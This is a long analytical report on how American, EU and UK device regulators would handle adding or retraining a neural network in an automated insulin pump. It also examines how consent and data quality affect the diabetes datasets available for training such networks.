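Repeating a failed test is reasonable if, say, a faulty cable spoiled the data. But the manufacturer investigates its own failure and has an interest in finding an outside cause. Suppose an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If the manufacturer found an excuse to repeat the test twice, and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be about 14%. An FDA inspector would need to see the records of all three tests, not just the last.

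A manufacturer that releases the failed version breaks the law. Departing from a plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or a court order. The FDA also asks manufacturers to plan for faults that appear only after release, including how they will monitor performance and whether they will return devices to the previous version.

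### What the wearer learns

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling, which includes the user manual, that the device uses machine learning and has a plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each update, the manufacturer should add a description of the change, the device's current performance and the supporting data. Section 515C allows the agency to require labelling where safe use depends on it, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

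The labelling should not describe changes that the manufacturer hasn't made yet, because this could mislead users. The public summary of the FDA's decision should describe the planned changes and the tests they must pass, although the manufacturer can withhold trade secrets. A wearer who reads only the manual will therefore learn that the network may change, but not what changes are planned.

A manufacturer could follow all the advice on labelling and still install each new version automatically on every pump without asking for permission.

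### Can a plan cover the first neural component?

Section 515C doesn't rule this out. It applies to all devices, with or without AI, and the FDA confirmed at the webinar that manufacturers can already submit plans for any of them. In August 2024 the agency also published draft guidance for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

The final guidance covers AI software "that the manufacturer intends to modify over time", and each of its examples starts with AI that the FDA has already authorised. It therefore doesn't establish when a new review is required for an update that adds AI to a device without any, such as a pump that doses with equations.

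Brian Schlossberg, a participant at the webinar, asked whether the manufacturer of an approved device whose algorithms don't use AI could submit a plan to improve them with AI methods. MiRa Jacobs of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence said "it depends" on the device and the scope of the change, and recommended discussing it with the agency first. Nicholas Petrick, deputy director of the division that studies AI software, called the approach "a little bit problematic". He said the AI might need studies very different from those that supported the original software, so it would be hard to write the plan without a device that already had some of that evidence.

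The replacement update is probably the one best suited to such a plan. The old algorithm supplies the correct answers, so the manufacturer could specify the test before training the network, for example by setting a maximum difference in dose between the two over any three hours. Petrick's objection is weaker here than for most AI, though the FDA would still have to trust a test for a network that did not exist yet.

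The new-function update is a poor candidate. It resembles adding collapsed-lung detection to the feeding-tube software, a change that needs a new application even though the device already contained AI. The pump would gain its first network and a new task together.

Even for the replacement update, a plan would save the manufacturer little. The FDA can authorise a plan only as part of an application for the device, so adding one to a pump already on sale requires a new 510(k). Baumhardt notes that the manufacturer can't establish its first plan through a special 510(k), a simpler application for changes to a company's own device. Since the manufacturer has to file a full application anyway, it might as well finish the network and submit that, along with a plan for later retraining. In practice, then, plans are for later changes to a neural component that the FDA has already reviewed.

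### How many plans exist

The FDA's list of AI devices has no field that records whether a device has a plan. Someone could still count the plans, since the FDA's authorisation letter for a device with a plan gives the plan's title and version, and the public summary should describe the planned changes. The count would be worth making because it could show whether any plan allows a change to software that controls treatment, and how many of the planned changes manufacturers have made.

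For now, the best guide to what a plan can contain is the kinds of change that the FDA considers suitable. These are better performance after retraining on new data, compatibility with new sources of input such as another model of scanner, and better performance for a particular group of the patients already covered. A new version of a glucose sensor could count as a new source of input, so a plan might let the pump's manufacturer adapt the network to it without another review.

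### The objection to predicates without AI

Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that this system is inadequate to ensure that AI devices are safe and effective. He told Reuters that manufacturers satisfy the FDA by citing earlier devices that had no AI. The agency's rules don't require most AI devices to be tested on patients. Manufacturers have long presented new devices as updates of old ones, but Everhart says AI adds uncertainty to this practice.

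Everhart objects that the standards the FDA applies to other products don't suit AI, so the US health department doesn't answer the objection by replying that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI. A better defence is that a 510(k) involves more than naming an older device. The FDA can reject a comparison if the new technology raises different questions of safety, and it can ask for performance data.

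The objection is weakest for the replacement update, because the network's only task is to give the same doses as the algorithm without AI, so the two should be compared. It is stronger for the new-function update, because the old device never did what the new one does. The special controls for dosing software reduce the problem by requiring clinical evidence in the review. Software outside this class, such as TruDi's, may have no such requirement.

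Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses the pump as its predicate to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. A later version can become a predicate only after going through its own 510(k). Without this rule, a manufacturer could justify a new device by comparing it with a network that the FDA had never examined.

### Fewer reviewers for harder questions

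All these safeguards depend on reviewers who can find the weak points in a network or a test plan. Former FDA staff told Reuters that the agency's AI scientists used to try to "break" devices' models by testing them in many clinical situations, and checked whether performance got worse over time. In early 2025, the FDA lost some of these scientists, who worked in Petrick's division, and about a third of the roughly 30 staff at the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which develops policy on AI devices.

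Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers, and one said reviewers are more likely to miss things without enough resources. The FDA is still recruiting, and these accounts don't show that a reviewer has missed a particular fault. But a reviewer has more to assess in a plan than in an ordinary application, because one decision may cover several later versions that nobody at the FDA will test.

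### The position in December 2026

The FDA is still working on two sets of rules for AI devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI, which produces text, images or audio (FDA, 2026). MedTech Dive notes that the paper isn't new policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Neither pump network is generative, since one outputs a dose and the other estimates whether the wearer has eaten. The paper could still matter to them indirectly. The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* discusses authorising a device while questions about its effectiveness remain. It says the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to do this, but might do it for other devices if it did so for generative AI.

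The other document affects the pump more directly. The FDA published it in January 2025 as draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and on what to include in an application. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. Baumhardt thinks the FDA should have finished this document before the one on plans, because this one is meant to cover the basic design and development of AI devices. Manufacturers currently have final guidance on changing a network the FDA has already reviewed, but only draft guidance on applying for their first one.

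## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same update?

To sell the pump in the European Union (EU), a manufacturer applies to a notified body rather than to an agency like the FDA. A notified body is a private organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices before sale. It assesses them under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021 and covers devices with and without AI. A second law, the AI Act of 2024, adds duties for AI in devices, but the duties that matter most for the pump don't apply yet. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates a network as part of the device.

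### A higher risk class than in the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and software that drives a device takes the device's class. A device that treats the patient based on its own measurements is in class III, and the regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. An automated insulin pump is therefore in the highest class in the EU, whereas the FDA puts the dosing software in the middle of its three classes. Adding a neural network doesn't change the EU class, which depends on the closed loop, not on how the software calculates doses. Pacemakers and other active implants are also in class III.

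A separate rule puts software that only informs decisions in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could cause serious harm (class IIb) or death (class III). A network on a phone that suggested new pump settings would probably be in one of the two higher classes.

For a class III device, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines that device's technical file, including the design, the risk analysis, the test results and the clinical evidence. For most devices in the middle classes, it examines only a sample of files. The MDR requires software to be reliable and developed according to the state of the art, but it has no rules on training data.

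### Changes to a certified device

In the EU, the manufacturer of a class III device needs the notified body's approval for any change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device". The US test for a cleared device includes the word "significantly", so the EU threshold is lower and closer to the one for US premarket approval. The notified body then decides whether a supplement to the existing certificate is enough or the manufacturer needs a new conformity assessment, the full procedure for showing that a device meets the law.

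The replacement update would need approval, since even a close copy of the old controller would sometimes give different doses. A supplement might be enough if the evidence is good. The new-function update is more likely to need a new assessment, because the pump would take over a decision from the wearer and the notified body would want clinical data on false meals.

EU guidance on older devices supports this reading. Devices certified under the previous rules can stay on sale for a transition period, but only if their design doesn't change significantly. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, says that changing an algorithm is significant, and so is replacing user input with a closed-loop algorithm. These descriptions fit the two updates almost exactly, so a pump with an old certificate would need full certification under the MDR before it could receive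 either.

The MDR has no counterpart to the American PCCP. If the manufacturer retrained its network every year, it would have to go back to the notified body with every version that could affect safety.

### When the AI Act treats a network as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties for products apply to high-risk systems. AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment under a law listed in Annex I of the Act and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The MDR is on that list, and a class III pump needs assessment by a notified body, so the network is high-risk if it is a safety component of the pump.

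*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers health or safety. Exclusions include AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or convenience.

Both networks would be safety components despite these exceptions, because another new paragraph covers any AI whose failure would endanger health. A manufacturer could not avoid this by describing the replacement update as performance optimisation because the network mainly saves computation, or the new-function update as a convenience because it spares the wearer from announcing meals. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* likewise advises that a component's realistic failure modes, not just its stated purpose, can make it high-risk.

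The duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and robustness, among other things. Human oversight is difficult for a pump that doses while its wearer sleeps. The manufacturer could provide an alarm and a way to switch off automatic dosing, but these help only if the wearer wakes up.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the intended purpose can also count. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current users continue to use the system, so it covers pumps that people already wear. The omnibus left both provisions unchanged.

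The word "affects" is open to interpretation. A retrained meal detector with fewer false detections complies at least as well as its predecessor, so a manufacturer could say that compliance is unaffected. But the Act's preamble refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which could include any retraining whose result is uncertain before testing.

The name of a technique doesn't determine whether an update requires recertification. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act gives no technical definition of fine-tuning as opposed to other modifications. It argues that whether a change requires recertification depends on the system's purpose, its risks and the effect of the change. For instance, even rounding a network's weights to save memory could alter the few doses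 that matter most.

Article 43(4) also exempts some changes from being substantial modifications, but only in systems that continue to learn after sale. The manufacturer must have determined the change in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Both pump networks are locked, so the manufacturer has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) instead. These probably lead to the same result, but it is less certain how detailed the plan has to be.

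### Could the first network qualify for the exemption?

The two provisions almost certainly don't cover this update, because they apply only to an AI system that has already been assessed. The old pump calculates doses with equations that engineers wrote. If those equations aren't AI under the Act, the pump never had a first assessment as an AI system, so the manufacturer couldn't have planned the network in one. The update would then put a new high-risk AI system on the market rather than modify an existing one, and the new system would need its own first assessment.

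The manufacturer could argue that the old controller was already AI. The Act's definition depends on whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a solver that searches for the best dose might do that. But then the old controller would have been a high-risk system, and the exemption would apply only if its assessment under the AI Act had already described the network. A pump certified before the high-risk duties start is unlikely to have had such an assessment.

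One could argue that the Act does not apply at all to the network in the replacement update, but the argument probably shouldn't succeed. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some machine-learning models that only approximate part of an optimisation problem to speed it up, and the replacement network does roughly that. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and they justify the exclusion partly by long-established use, which neural dosing doesn't have.

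A manufacturer designing a new pump could include the network from the start, switched off, and have the notified body assess it. Turning the network on later would then be a planned change. This doesn't help the 100,000 people whose pumps have no network.

A change that qualifies for the exemption avoids only the new assessment under the AI Act. The MDR still requires approval if the change could affect safety or performance, so a manufacturer currently gains little by planning its retraining in advance.

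### What is in force in December 2026

The omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This is a one-year delay for devices, and the reasons given in the omnibus are late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. A pump with a neural network therefore has to comply with the MDR on 6 December 2026, but not yet with the high-risk duties.

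The EU AI Act's duties generally don't apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that released its network in July 2028 would probably avoid the duties until the first major retraining, which gives it a reason to rush an update that it should take time over.

Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, where the high-risk duties apply in full. One notified body will check compliance with those duties as part of the device assessment, so the pump won't need two approvals. Notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

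As a compromise, the omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where device law already gives equal or better protection. Those rules may limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, but not those in Article 43, so the Commission can't use them to relax the rule on substantial modifications.

A separate regulation of 4 May 2026 has also been adopted to make the work of notified bodies more predictable and consistent, according to *MedTech Monthly* (2026), the newsletter of the device industry association MedTech Europe.

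### The proposal to revise the device rules

The Commission published a much broader proposal on 16 December 2025, and it is not yet law. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes after certification that need no prior notification, those that need no prior approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a change control plan. The manufacturer could then make the changes in the plan without fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. A Commission official told RAPS that these plans could cover software, including AI.

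Relief might come slowly even if the proposal passes. Baker McKenzie points out that notified bodies would first have to update their procedures and perhaps their contracts with manufacturers.

Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* lists other proposed changes that matter for AI. Certificates could be valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews, instead of for at most five years. The deadline for reporting some serious incidents would double to 30 days, but not for deaths or serious deterioration in health. The proposal also aims to put more software in class I, although Gleiss Lutz doubts that its wording would do so. Software that did move to class I would usually need no notified body, in which case it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act. The pump would not benefit from this change, because its closed loop determines its class.

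The most disputed part of the December proposal would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* explains that the European Parliament voted for a similar move in March 2026, with amendments covering every law in Section A. In May, negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep medical devices in Section A. Parliament's position of 16 June replaced its March amendments, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Gleiss Lutz concludes that the move will not happen, but the December proposal is still under negotiation, and MedTech Europe intends to keep pressing for the move there.

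The Council had no agreed position on the proposal in June 2026. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* describes support for its aims and a need for more work, and ministers passed the proposal to the Irish presidency. In Parliament, the public health committee's revisions largely retain the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament was due to vote in December. If Parliament voted in favour, the proposal would still need the Council's agreement.

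If the change plans and the move to Section B both became law, a device's first network could in principle reach patients under a plan. Baker McKenzie's description does not limit plans to devices that already contain AI, and the AI Act would no longer require a first assessment. A notified body could still reject such a plan.

### Double regulation or a gap?

MedTech Europe (2026) wants device law to contain the AI requirements, so that manufacturers don't face overlapping obligations. The obligations do overlap, since the MDR and the AI Act both require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer that has to satisfy both may spend time matching documents that it could have spent testing the network.

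Supporters of the move say it would not weaken protection. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends Parliament's March position on the grounds that safeguards such as human oversight and data governance would remain, and that the usual notified bodies would check them under device law. The association itself warned that simplification could otherwise remove AI-specific obligations.

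Whether the safeguards would remain depends on what replaces them. According to Gleiss Lutz, the December proposal would stop the AI Act's substantive requirements from applying to devices, but the Commission would have to take them into account when it adopted further rules. Until it adopted those rules, a notified body could apply only the MDR's general software requirements, which don't mention training data. One commentator who welcomed the move told Medical Device Network to expect a "disorderly transition".

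The omnibus handled machinery more carefully than the device proposal handles devices. It moved machinery to Section B but, expressly to avoid a legal gap, required the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law with effect by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline in the device proposal would answer much of the objection. Without one, keeping devices in Section A is safer for software that doses insulin, especially now that one notified body can do both checks.

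### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, which follow the EU's older rules. British approved bodies do the work of the EU's notified bodies. The older rules have no special class for closed-loop systems, so the pump is probably in class IIb, and an approved body would have to review either update as a substantial change. For now, Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so a manufacturer with EU approval may not need separate British approval. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

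The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports change plans in principle. In October 2023, it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for such plans. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, based on risk and on evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The principles don't exempt any change from review. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the EU proposal, the reforms would broadly bring EU law closer to current policy in Great Britain.

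The MHRA also works with companies to test AI products under supervision, in a programme called the AI Airlock. Its 2024–25 pilot included software that predicts severe outcomes in chronic lung disease and software that drafts part of a radiology report. The pilot covered problems such as explaining predictions to clinicians and catching invented statements in generated text. None of these products controls treatment, so the pilot offers little guidance on a network that sets doses.

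A national commission on AI in healthcare has considered broader reform. Its call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure general opinion.

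The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central criticism is that current approaches suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It recommends continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, as summarised in the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

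Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* describes the idea most relevant to the pump. A new AI product would start with a limited authorisation, named after the L-plate that learner drivers display in Britain. This could suit the new-function update, which might go first to a few hundred people who often miss meal doses. The manufacturer would get a wider authorisation only after it had counted the false meals. The recommendations are advice, and the government is to respond separately.

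### The two updates in three jurisdictions

The table shows the position in December 2026. The UK column is for Great Britain.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk class | II (dosing software) | III | Probably IIb |
| Replacement update | New 510(k), with the old algorithm as the obvious predicate | Notified body's approval, perhaps as a supplement | Approved body's review, or EU approval |
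| New-function update | New 510(k), or De Novo if no predicate fits | Notified body's approval, probably after a new assessment | Approved body's review, or EU approval |
| Later retraining | No new application if it follows an authorised PCCP | Approval if it could affect safety or performance; change plans only proposed | Review if substantial; principles for plans, but no exemption |
| Duties specific to AI | Guidance, not binding | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | None in law |

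Because the rules on retraining differ, the same pump could run different networks in different markets. If the manufacturer improved its meal detector every year under a US plan, American wearers might get each version months before Europeans, who would have to wait for a notified body to review it. Europeans would get improvements later, but they would also avoid any fault that the first users discovered. The manufacturer would have to maintain and monitor several versions at once.

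## What difference do consented, high-quality training data make?

Unless it relies entirely on simulation, the manufacturer needs data from people with diabetes to train either network. The data can be good enough to train something that doses insulin even if those people did not agree to this use, and vice versa, though people often treat consent and quality as the same question.

### Permission and fitness

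People have consented to a use of their data if they knew what the use was, could refuse, and agreed. Someone who lets a clinic see their glucose readings has not agreed to let a company train a commercial product on those readings. Quality covers the accuracy of the readings, the correctness of labels (such as the time of each meal), the range of patients and situations, and whether anyone can trace where a record came from. It also depends on the purpose, since excellent data on exercise can be nearly useless for detecting meals.

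Data can be both consented and high-quality, only one of these, or neither. The Type 1 Diabetes Exercise Initiative (T1DEXI) recruited adult volunteers for a four-week study of exercise in which everyone wore the same model of glucose sensor. Tidepool, a US nonprofit that makes diabetes software, collects data from users who choose to donate it, but they record their meals however they like. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom didn't know. In 2022 an artist found photographs that her doctor had taken of her face in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images and captions for training image models.

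| | Good for the purpose | Poor for the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People agreed | T1DEXI, for studying glucose during exercise | Tidepool's donated meal records, for learning exactly when people eat |
| People did not agree | Royal Free records, for testing kidney-injury alerts on real blood tests | Medical photographs in LAION-5B, for learning diagnosis from unchecked captions |

### What research data a pump maker can use

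*MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 datasets on type 1 diabetes, covering 3,135 people and 1,228 patient-years with both glucose and insulin data. That is large for the field. In a review the paper cites, nearly half of the deep-learning studies on glucose forecasting used OhioT1DM, a dataset of 12 people. But 100,000 pumps would record as many patient-years in four and a half days.

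Most of this collection isn't available for a commercial product. According to *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), the licence for the combined dataset allows only non-commercial research and education. Five of the original datasets have a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, but together they cover 90 people and 9.5 patient-years. A licence gives only the permission of whoever controls the dataset, so the manufacturer has to read the consent forms to find out what the participants agreed to.

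Trials usually have the clearest consent forms. The 54 people in *DiaTrend* consented to the studies they joined and to sharing their data openly with other researchers. T1DEXI's exercise data are available through Vivli, a platform where researchers apply for access to trial data. *MetaboNet* includes 493 T1DEXI participants, with 31 patient-years of data. These records would be valuable for testing a dosing network because exercise can keep lowering glucose for hours. However, four weeks per person will capture few illnesses, and a person who agreed to research on exercise may not have expected a company to build a product from the results.

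Trial data can also lack the carbohydrate records a meal detector needs. Four of the larger trials in the collection, with 657 participants, have none.

### Donated data

Of the data sources, Tidepool's project has the consent that most clearly covers use by a pump manufacturer. According to Tidepool's sign-up instructions, new users see a short introduction and choose whether to continue to the consent form. In *Fuel the next generation of diabetes innovation*, Tidepool tells donors that it licenses datasets to device makers as well as academics, under agreements that forbid attempts to identify people. Donors can direct 10% of the proceeds to diabetes charities. They can stop donating data at any time, but the consent form states that Tidepool can't recall data it has already shared.

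*Our Largest Dataset Yet* (Schoenen, 2025) reports that more than 50,000 people have donated data to Tidepool. The dataset does not account for gender, race, income or geography, and users don't have to state which type of diabetes they have. Tidepool does not offer donation to patients whose clinic created their account.

Protecting donors' privacy lowers the quality of the data somewhat. Before sharing the data, Tidepool removes free-text notes, photographs and device serial numbers, and some device makers don't allow it to include even the brand and model. A note that a sensor fell off, or a photograph of lunch, may be the label the engineers want most. Removing the notes and photographs is still right, because donors agreed to share their data on the understanding that nobody would identify them.

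The OpenAPS Data Commons collects data from people who build their own automated insulin systems with open-source software. Its consent is the broadest of all. According to OpenAPS, donors accept that data they share publicly "may be used for any purpose" and that copies may remain after they withdraw. The project also expects anyone who uses its data to share results with the community fairly openly, which a manufacturer may not want to do. *Glucose Variability Analysis in Two Large-Scale and Real-World Data Sets* reports that the Commons holds more than 46,070 days of glucose data, about 126 years. *MetaboNet* includes 88 patient-years with insulin records from 173 people in this source, and sex is missing for 57% of these people.

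### Telemetry, simulation and web data

The manufacturer's own telemetry would be much larger than any of these. It also comes from the right pump and sensor, whereas 65% of the people in *MetaboNet* wore the Dexcom G6, which went on sale in 2018. Terms of service commonly let a company use data to improve its products. But agreeing to them is hard to call a free choice, because few people read them and refusing may mean losing the app that shows the glucose readings.

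The manufacturer could separate two uses of pump data that such terms tend to merge. It needs some data from every pump to find faults, and the law requires it to monitor devices after sale. Training a new network is a different purpose, so the manufacturer could ask for consent to it separately and leave the pump fully working for anyone who says no.

Simulated patients avoid most of the consent problem, although the simulator is based on measurements from real people. They also have perfect labels, because the program records when each virtual patient ate. Both UVA's fully described network and the Oregon meal detector were trained on simulated data. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, and they may have left out sensor faults.

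General-purpose models, which developers train on huge amounts of web data before adapting them to particular tasks, are the least suitable source. They are far too big for a pump with tens of kilobytes to spare. A manufacturer might still use one on a server, for instance to turn written food diaries into carbohydrate estimates for training, but it usually couldn't say whose data the model was trained on or whether those people had agreed. Testing is also awkward because the model may do well on a public diabetes dataset simply because the answers were in the web data.

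### Who says yes

Asking for permission changes who is in the data. de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health*, reviewed 15 studies of consent to reuse health records for research. On average, 84% of people agreed when they had to opt in. In the only study that used both methods, 21% of those asked to opt in did so, while 95.6% of those who could opt out stayed in. People who opted in were more likely to be male, and had more education and higher incomes.

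Volunteers in diabetes research are unusual too. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed people who had just started using Loop, a do-it-yourself dosing app. *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology* surveyed users of a commercial pump. *Associations between daily step count classifications and continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (Turner, Marak and colleagues, 2024) analysed T1DEXI. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Users* covers people who replied to a survey on open-source systems. The table includes their mean HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over about three months. The usual adult target is below 7%.

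| | People analysed | Mean HbA1c | Other characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Loop users | 558 | 6.8% | 91% White, under 1% Black; 70% with household income of $100,000 or more |
| Control-IQ survey | 1,435 | 6.9% | 89.9% White, 1.7% Black; 2.7% on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes |
| T1DEXI | 464 | 6.6% | 73% female |
| Open-source survey | 383 | 5.9%, self-reported | 53% male |

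For comparison, the average in the T1D Exchange, a registry of patients at US diabetes clinics, was 8.4% in 2016–2018.

Consent doesn't explain all of that difference. People who have a pump or build their own system probably differ from other patients before anyone asks them for data. Only a comparison between those who agreed and those who declined would isolate the effect of asking. That effect could be large, since only 34% of the 9,085 pump users invited to the Control-IQ survey enrolled, and 16% completed both questionnaires. Studies also lose people after they agree. Lum and colleagues excluded 241 of the 799 new Loop users who consented, nearly always because they had supplied too little data or none.

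Researchers who acknowledge that their sample underrepresents a group can still measure the gap wrongly. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* compares the 2.8% of its participants who were Black with a figure of 12.1%, which appears to be the share of Black adults in the US who have diabetes. The right comparison is the share of people with type 1 diabetes who are Black.

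Ethnicity by itself gives a pump's dosing algorithm very little information, but it can correlate with differences in diet, working hours and access to care. Lum and colleagues had five Black participants, too few for engineers to check how well a network works for that group. Glucose control matters more directly. According to Schoenen, the median Tidepool donor spends about nine minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, or roughly two of the day's 288 readings. A network trained on data from such people would have few examples of the situations in which an error is most dangerous.

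The manufacturer should still ask for consent. If only 21% of the pump's wearers opted in, it would collect 21,000 patient-years of data every year, about 17 times what *MetaboNet* holds. More data from the same mix of volunteers would not correct the skew, however. Suppose a group makes up 10% of wearers and 2% of those who opt in. Engineers can count each of its records five times in training, but this also magnifies the quirks of the few members who opted in. It would be better to recruit more people from the group, for example through clinics that treat patients on low incomes, with forms in several languages and payment for their time.

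### Labels, and what willing participants can add

Data used with permission can still be unreliable, as meal records show. Wolff and colleagues warn that they can't reliably tell zeros from missing entries for carbohydrates in their data. A zero may mean that the person didn't eat, or that they ate and recorded nothing. In the Tidepool data behind *Hypoglycemia risk with physical activity in type 1 diabetes*, people entered carbohydrates at inconsistent times relative to eating.

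Suppose someone eats three meals a day and fails to record one in five. A network trained on these records would learn to ignore the glucose rise after an unrecorded meal, even though it is meant to detect forgotten meals. Testing it against such records would also overstate its false detections. If the network detected 83% of meals, as the Oregon one did, it would find about 0.5 unrecorded meals a day, and engineers would count each as a false detection. A network with a true rate of 0.5 false detections a day would appear to have about one a day.

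People who have knowingly joined a study can help identify which rises in glucose follow meals. The pump could prompt them with "Did you just eat?" after every sharp rise, and a smaller group could eat weighed meals at known times. A company that relies on a clause in its terms of service could ask its users the same question, but it would have to explain why, and would then have little reason not to ask for consent.

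A careful study also keeps a record of where its data came from. If a batch of sensors later turned out to read 10 mg/dL too low, engineers could find the affected records and correct or remove them. They can't do this with donated data if the serial numbers have been removed.

Some faults are invisible without such a history. One dataset in *MetaboNet*, HUPA-UCM, seems to have no missing glucose readings because its makers filled the gaps with straight lines. A network trained on it might learn that glucose moves in straight lines when a sensor fails. Wolff and colleagues also found 788 duplicated days from five people who had contributed to more than one dataset. If the duplicates had been left in, the same day could have appeared in both the training and test data, and the network would have looked better than it was.

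### An imitator copies mistakes too

For the replacement update, perfect consent and perfect records still wouldn't correct the old algorithm's errors. The error in any dose has two parts:

error = (network's dose − old algorithm's dose) + (old algorithm's dose − right dose)

Training by imitation reduces only the difference between the copy and the old algorithm. If the old algorithm gives 0.2 units too much in the hour after exercise, a perfect copy will do the same, and a copy that is off by up to 0.03 units will give between 0.17 and 0.23 units too much.

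A network trained to imitate people can average out their random mistakes. If half of them took a unit too much for a certain meal and half took a unit too little, a network trained to minimise the average squared error would settle near the right dose. Imitating the old algorithm would not remove its mistakes, because the algorithm makes the same one every time the same situation occurs. Mistakes that most people share, such as underestimating large meals, would also remain.

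Real patients' data can still improve the replacement update by supplying situations that the simulator lacks. For example, engineers could run the old algorithm on recordings from T1DEXI and add its doses to the training data. They would then know that the network copies the algorithm accurately after real exercise. They would have to judge separately whether the algorithm's doses were right, based on what happened to people's glucose.

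### What regulators ask for, and what companies disclose

Device regulators ask mostly about data quality. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also requires manufacturers to examine the data for bias and to document where personal data came from and the purpose for which they were first collected. This documentation relates indirectly to consent, because it would reveal a mismatch between the original purpose and the new one. These requirements don't apply to devices until August 2028.

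In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they collected and labelled their data, how they kept test data separate, and how the patients in the data compare with those who will use the device. Its main concern in the guidance is whether the evidence applies to US patients.

Few of the answers are public. Of the 505 AI devices for which Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study, 28.7% had results by sex and 23.2% had results by age group, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices and found ethnicity reported for only 3.6%. These figures come from public summaries, so the FDA may have seen more. They also mostly describe the patients in the tests, and a device trained on badly skewed data can still pass a well-balanced test. But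 wearers and their doctors usually can't find out whether a network has worked for people like the wearer.

### When permission is missing

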